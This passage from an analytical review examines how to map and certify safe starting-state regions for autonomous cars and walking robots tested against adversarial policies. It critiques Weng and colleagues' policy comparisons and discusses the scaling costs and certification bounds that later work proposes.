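From the overlap that Weng and colleagues report, about 52% of the state space was safe against both the hybrid and learned policies, and about 10% was safe against neither. A regulator who tested only with the learned policy, which has by far the highest failure rate, would approve about 59% of the state space. The car is unsafe against the hybrid policy in about 12% of those approved states, or about 7% of the whole state space.

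The maps also agree well with the measured failure rates. About 41% of the state space lies outside the learned policy's safe region, and its failure rate is 40.7%. For the hybrid policy, the figures are about 17% and 16.4%. The regions therefore seem to be about the right size, although this doesn't confirm their exact borders.

The method showed that a braking lead car is a harsher test than one that holds its speed, as most engineers would have guessed. It did not rank the three sophisticated policies, which are the ones a tester would most want help choosing between. The lack of a ranking is still useful, because ranking by failure rate would have put the learned policy first and suggested that the other two were unnecessary.

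### A late attack and an early one

Weng and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with one starting state. The lead car is 10 m ahead of the tested car, in the lane to its left, and drives at 20 m/s. The tested car drives at 5 m/s and can change lanes.

The learned policy cuts in and brakes too early. The tested car brakes to a stop behind it without a collision.

Under the hybrid policy, the lead car stays in the next lane much longer. It starts out 15 m/s faster than the tested car, so at first the gap grows and the time to collision is negative. The lead car has to slow down until the tested car is catching up. It then cuts in and brakes, and the tested car hits it.

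The tested car has probably sped up in its clear lane by then. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 2 m to stop from 5 m/s but almost 19 m from 15 m/s. The learned policy controls both speed and lane, so in principle it could wait too. But a policy can do well in training by causing many collisions overall and still fail to cause one from particular states where it could have.

### Twenty comparisons

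The five policies form 20 ordered pairs. For each pair, Weng and colleagues used their comparison procedure to test the claim that the first policy is at least as aggressive as the second, choosing one of the two car controllers at random for each run. Ten comparisons accepted the claim after exactly 917 runs, and six refuted it with a collision. The other four required a full map of the second policy's region, which took 2,398 runs on average.

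Weng and colleagues say that the procedure agreed with the complete maps, but they don't list the outcome for each pair, and the totals don't seem to fit with that agreement. According to the maps for the lane-changing controller, only seven of the 20 claims are true, one for each pair that could be ranked, so the procedure should have rejected the other 13. But it can reject a claim only after finding a collision or completing a full map, which happened in at most ten comparisons. It must therefore have accepted at least three claims that those maps contradict.

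The coarser grid could explain this. For the 20 comparisons, each neighbourhood extended 10 m to either side of its centre instead of 5 m. On this grid, steady driving and braking might have the same safe region, and the procedure would then accept both orders. Mixing the two controllers could also have changed the regions. Without the results for each pair, readers can't tell whether the procedure made mistakes.

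The procedure also saves no runs when a tester wants to compare all five policies in both directions. Each policy is the supposedly harsher one in four of the 20 comparisons, so the tester has to map all five safe regions anyway and can then make every comparison without further runs. The procedure is more useful for comparing one new policy with an established test whose safe region is known.

### What mapping costs as systems grow

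Small maps take few enough runs to be practical. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling*, mapped safe regions for several simulated legged robots, using two or three state variables per task. Fifteen maps for a humanoid robot called Digit took an average of 619 runs each, including the 342 clean runs required at the end and about 116 runs that ended in a fall or failed at the start. Each run lasted at most ten seconds, so the average map took less than two hours of walking.

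These maps were also repeatable. For sudden changes in walking speed, Weng and colleagues mapped each of six combinations of robot and controller five times with different random seeds, and the five maps for each combination were identical. When they raised the allowed chance of accepting an unsafe set from 0.1% to 1%, the lowest agreement among five maps was 90%.

The maps showed weaknesses that a failure rate would not show. When the commanded speed alternated between fast and slow, one Cassie controller handled slow and very rapid switching but fell at rates in between. The physical Digit robot had a similar problem with its manufacturer's controller, which a firmware update seems to have fixed.

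The number of neighbourhoods grows exponentially, and the growth is already steep for cars. If their centres are 5 m, one lane and 5 m/s apart, the lead-car experiment has 11 × 3 × 6 × 6 = 1,188 neighbourhoods. A second surrounding car would add another gap, offset and speed, multiplying the number by 198 to about 235,000. There would still be 917 clean runs at the end, but the search for the region could take far longer.

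In their 2021 experiment with two mobile robots and six variables, Weng and colleagues used an average of 5,250 runs on a grid that needs at least 250,000 neighbourhoods, so at most about one neighbourhood in 48 served as a starting point. This can be enough to estimate the size of the safe region, but it is weaker evidence that one region lies entirely inside another, because that depends on every state.

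A coarser grid needs fewer runs but hides differences between policies. In the 20 comparisons, a neighbourhood centred on a gap of 10 m covered all gaps from 0 m (bumpers touching) to 20 m. Two policies could differ greatly within that range and still get the same map. Weng and colleagues suggest using expert knowledge to start the search close to the expected region. This saves runs, but the tester no longer treats the system as a complete black box.

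### Certifying a region in fewer runs

A tester who already has a candidate region may not need to map it, because the importance-sampling limit that Dietrich and colleagues published in 2026 applies to a given set of starting states. They fit a statistical model to early runs, choose further runs near the predicted border between passes and failures, and draw a simple shape around the predicted failures. They then sample heavily inside that shape. In their braking-car example, this tightened the limit much faster than random testing did.

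Dietrich and colleagues' drone example had 12 variables, far more than any of the maps above. The drone had to be above 0.92 m within one second and stay between that height and 1.5 m for the rest of a five-second flight. The failures depended only on the variables related to height, so they could describe the failure region in two dimensions. The example therefore doesn't show that the method can find a failure region that depends on all 12 variables.

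After a million runs, their limit for the drone was only slightly tighter than random testing's (1.38% against 1.43%), but if those figures are right, random testing would have needed around 30 million runs to get as close to the true rate. However, 1.38% is slightly lower than their formula should allow. They drew 15% of the runs from the predicted failure region and set β to one in a million. Even if every one of those runs had failed and all failures had equal weight, the formula would give a limit of about 1.39% on average. Random testing could match that with about seven million runs, so a sevenfold saving is a more plausible upper estimate. The million runs also don't include those used to find the failure region.

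This method wouldn't reduce the 917 clean runs in the comparison of two testing policies. If no run fails, the estimate and its variance are zero, and the limit becomes

7W ln(2/β) / (3(n − 1))

where W is the largest possible weight and n is the number of runs. With β = 0.0001, bringing this below 1% takes about 2,300 runs even if W is 1, its smallest possible value. If half of the runs target the dangerous region, W is 2 and the number rises to about 4,600. Targeted runs could still help when the claim is false, because they should reach a collision sooner. The limit is also more useful than the zero-failure bound for regions in which a few failures are acceptable, since a single failure doesn't end the test.

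The limit also depends on assumptions that more runs can't check. DNV, in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, cautions that the simulator must represent the real system well enough and that the assumed operating conditions must be appropriate. (DNV is an assurance company that employs one of Dietrich's co-authors.)

Another approach avoids exponential growth by assuming more about the system. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proves that the number of simulator runs needs to grow only linearly with the number of variables if the system is *monotone*, meaning that a state that starts at or above another in every variable stays at or above it. Two runs, from the lowest and highest corners of a box of starting states, therefore enclose all runs that start in the box. The result also assumes that the number of boxes needed to cover the relevant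 states and inputs doesn't grow with the number of variables. Walking robots are unlikely to meet these conditions, since Cassie once fell after a weaker push but withstood a stronger one.

### Missing evidence

The group that proposed the ranking also ran the experiments that rank testing policies. An independent team could repeat them, since Weng and colleagues have published code for the driving simulation and the mapping method. The most useful addition would be a full list of outcomes for the 20 comparisons. Mapping the same lead-car policy several times would also show how much two maps differ by chance. If maps of the same policy differ by 1%, the differences of 6% to 7% between the harshest policies are convincing, but if they differ by 5%, much of the disagreement could be noise.

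Researchers also need to test whether a ranking carries over to new systems. A regulator would like to establish once that one policy is harsher than another, then run only the harsher one on future cars. The two car controllers gave nearly the same ranking, which is encouraging, but both use the same braking model. A stronger test would rank the policies on several cars, then check whether states that are safe against the harsher policy are also safe against the milder one on cars from other makers.

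High-dimensional systems are the largest gap in the evidence. Policies have so far been ranked only on systems that Weng and colleagues described with two or four variables, although Cassie has 20 degrees of freedom. The researchers treated everything else, such as road friction or the exact position of the robot's legs, as random disturbance. Adding such variables one at a time would show how quickly the number of runs grows in practice, and whether policies that looked comparable still do when the system is described in more detail.
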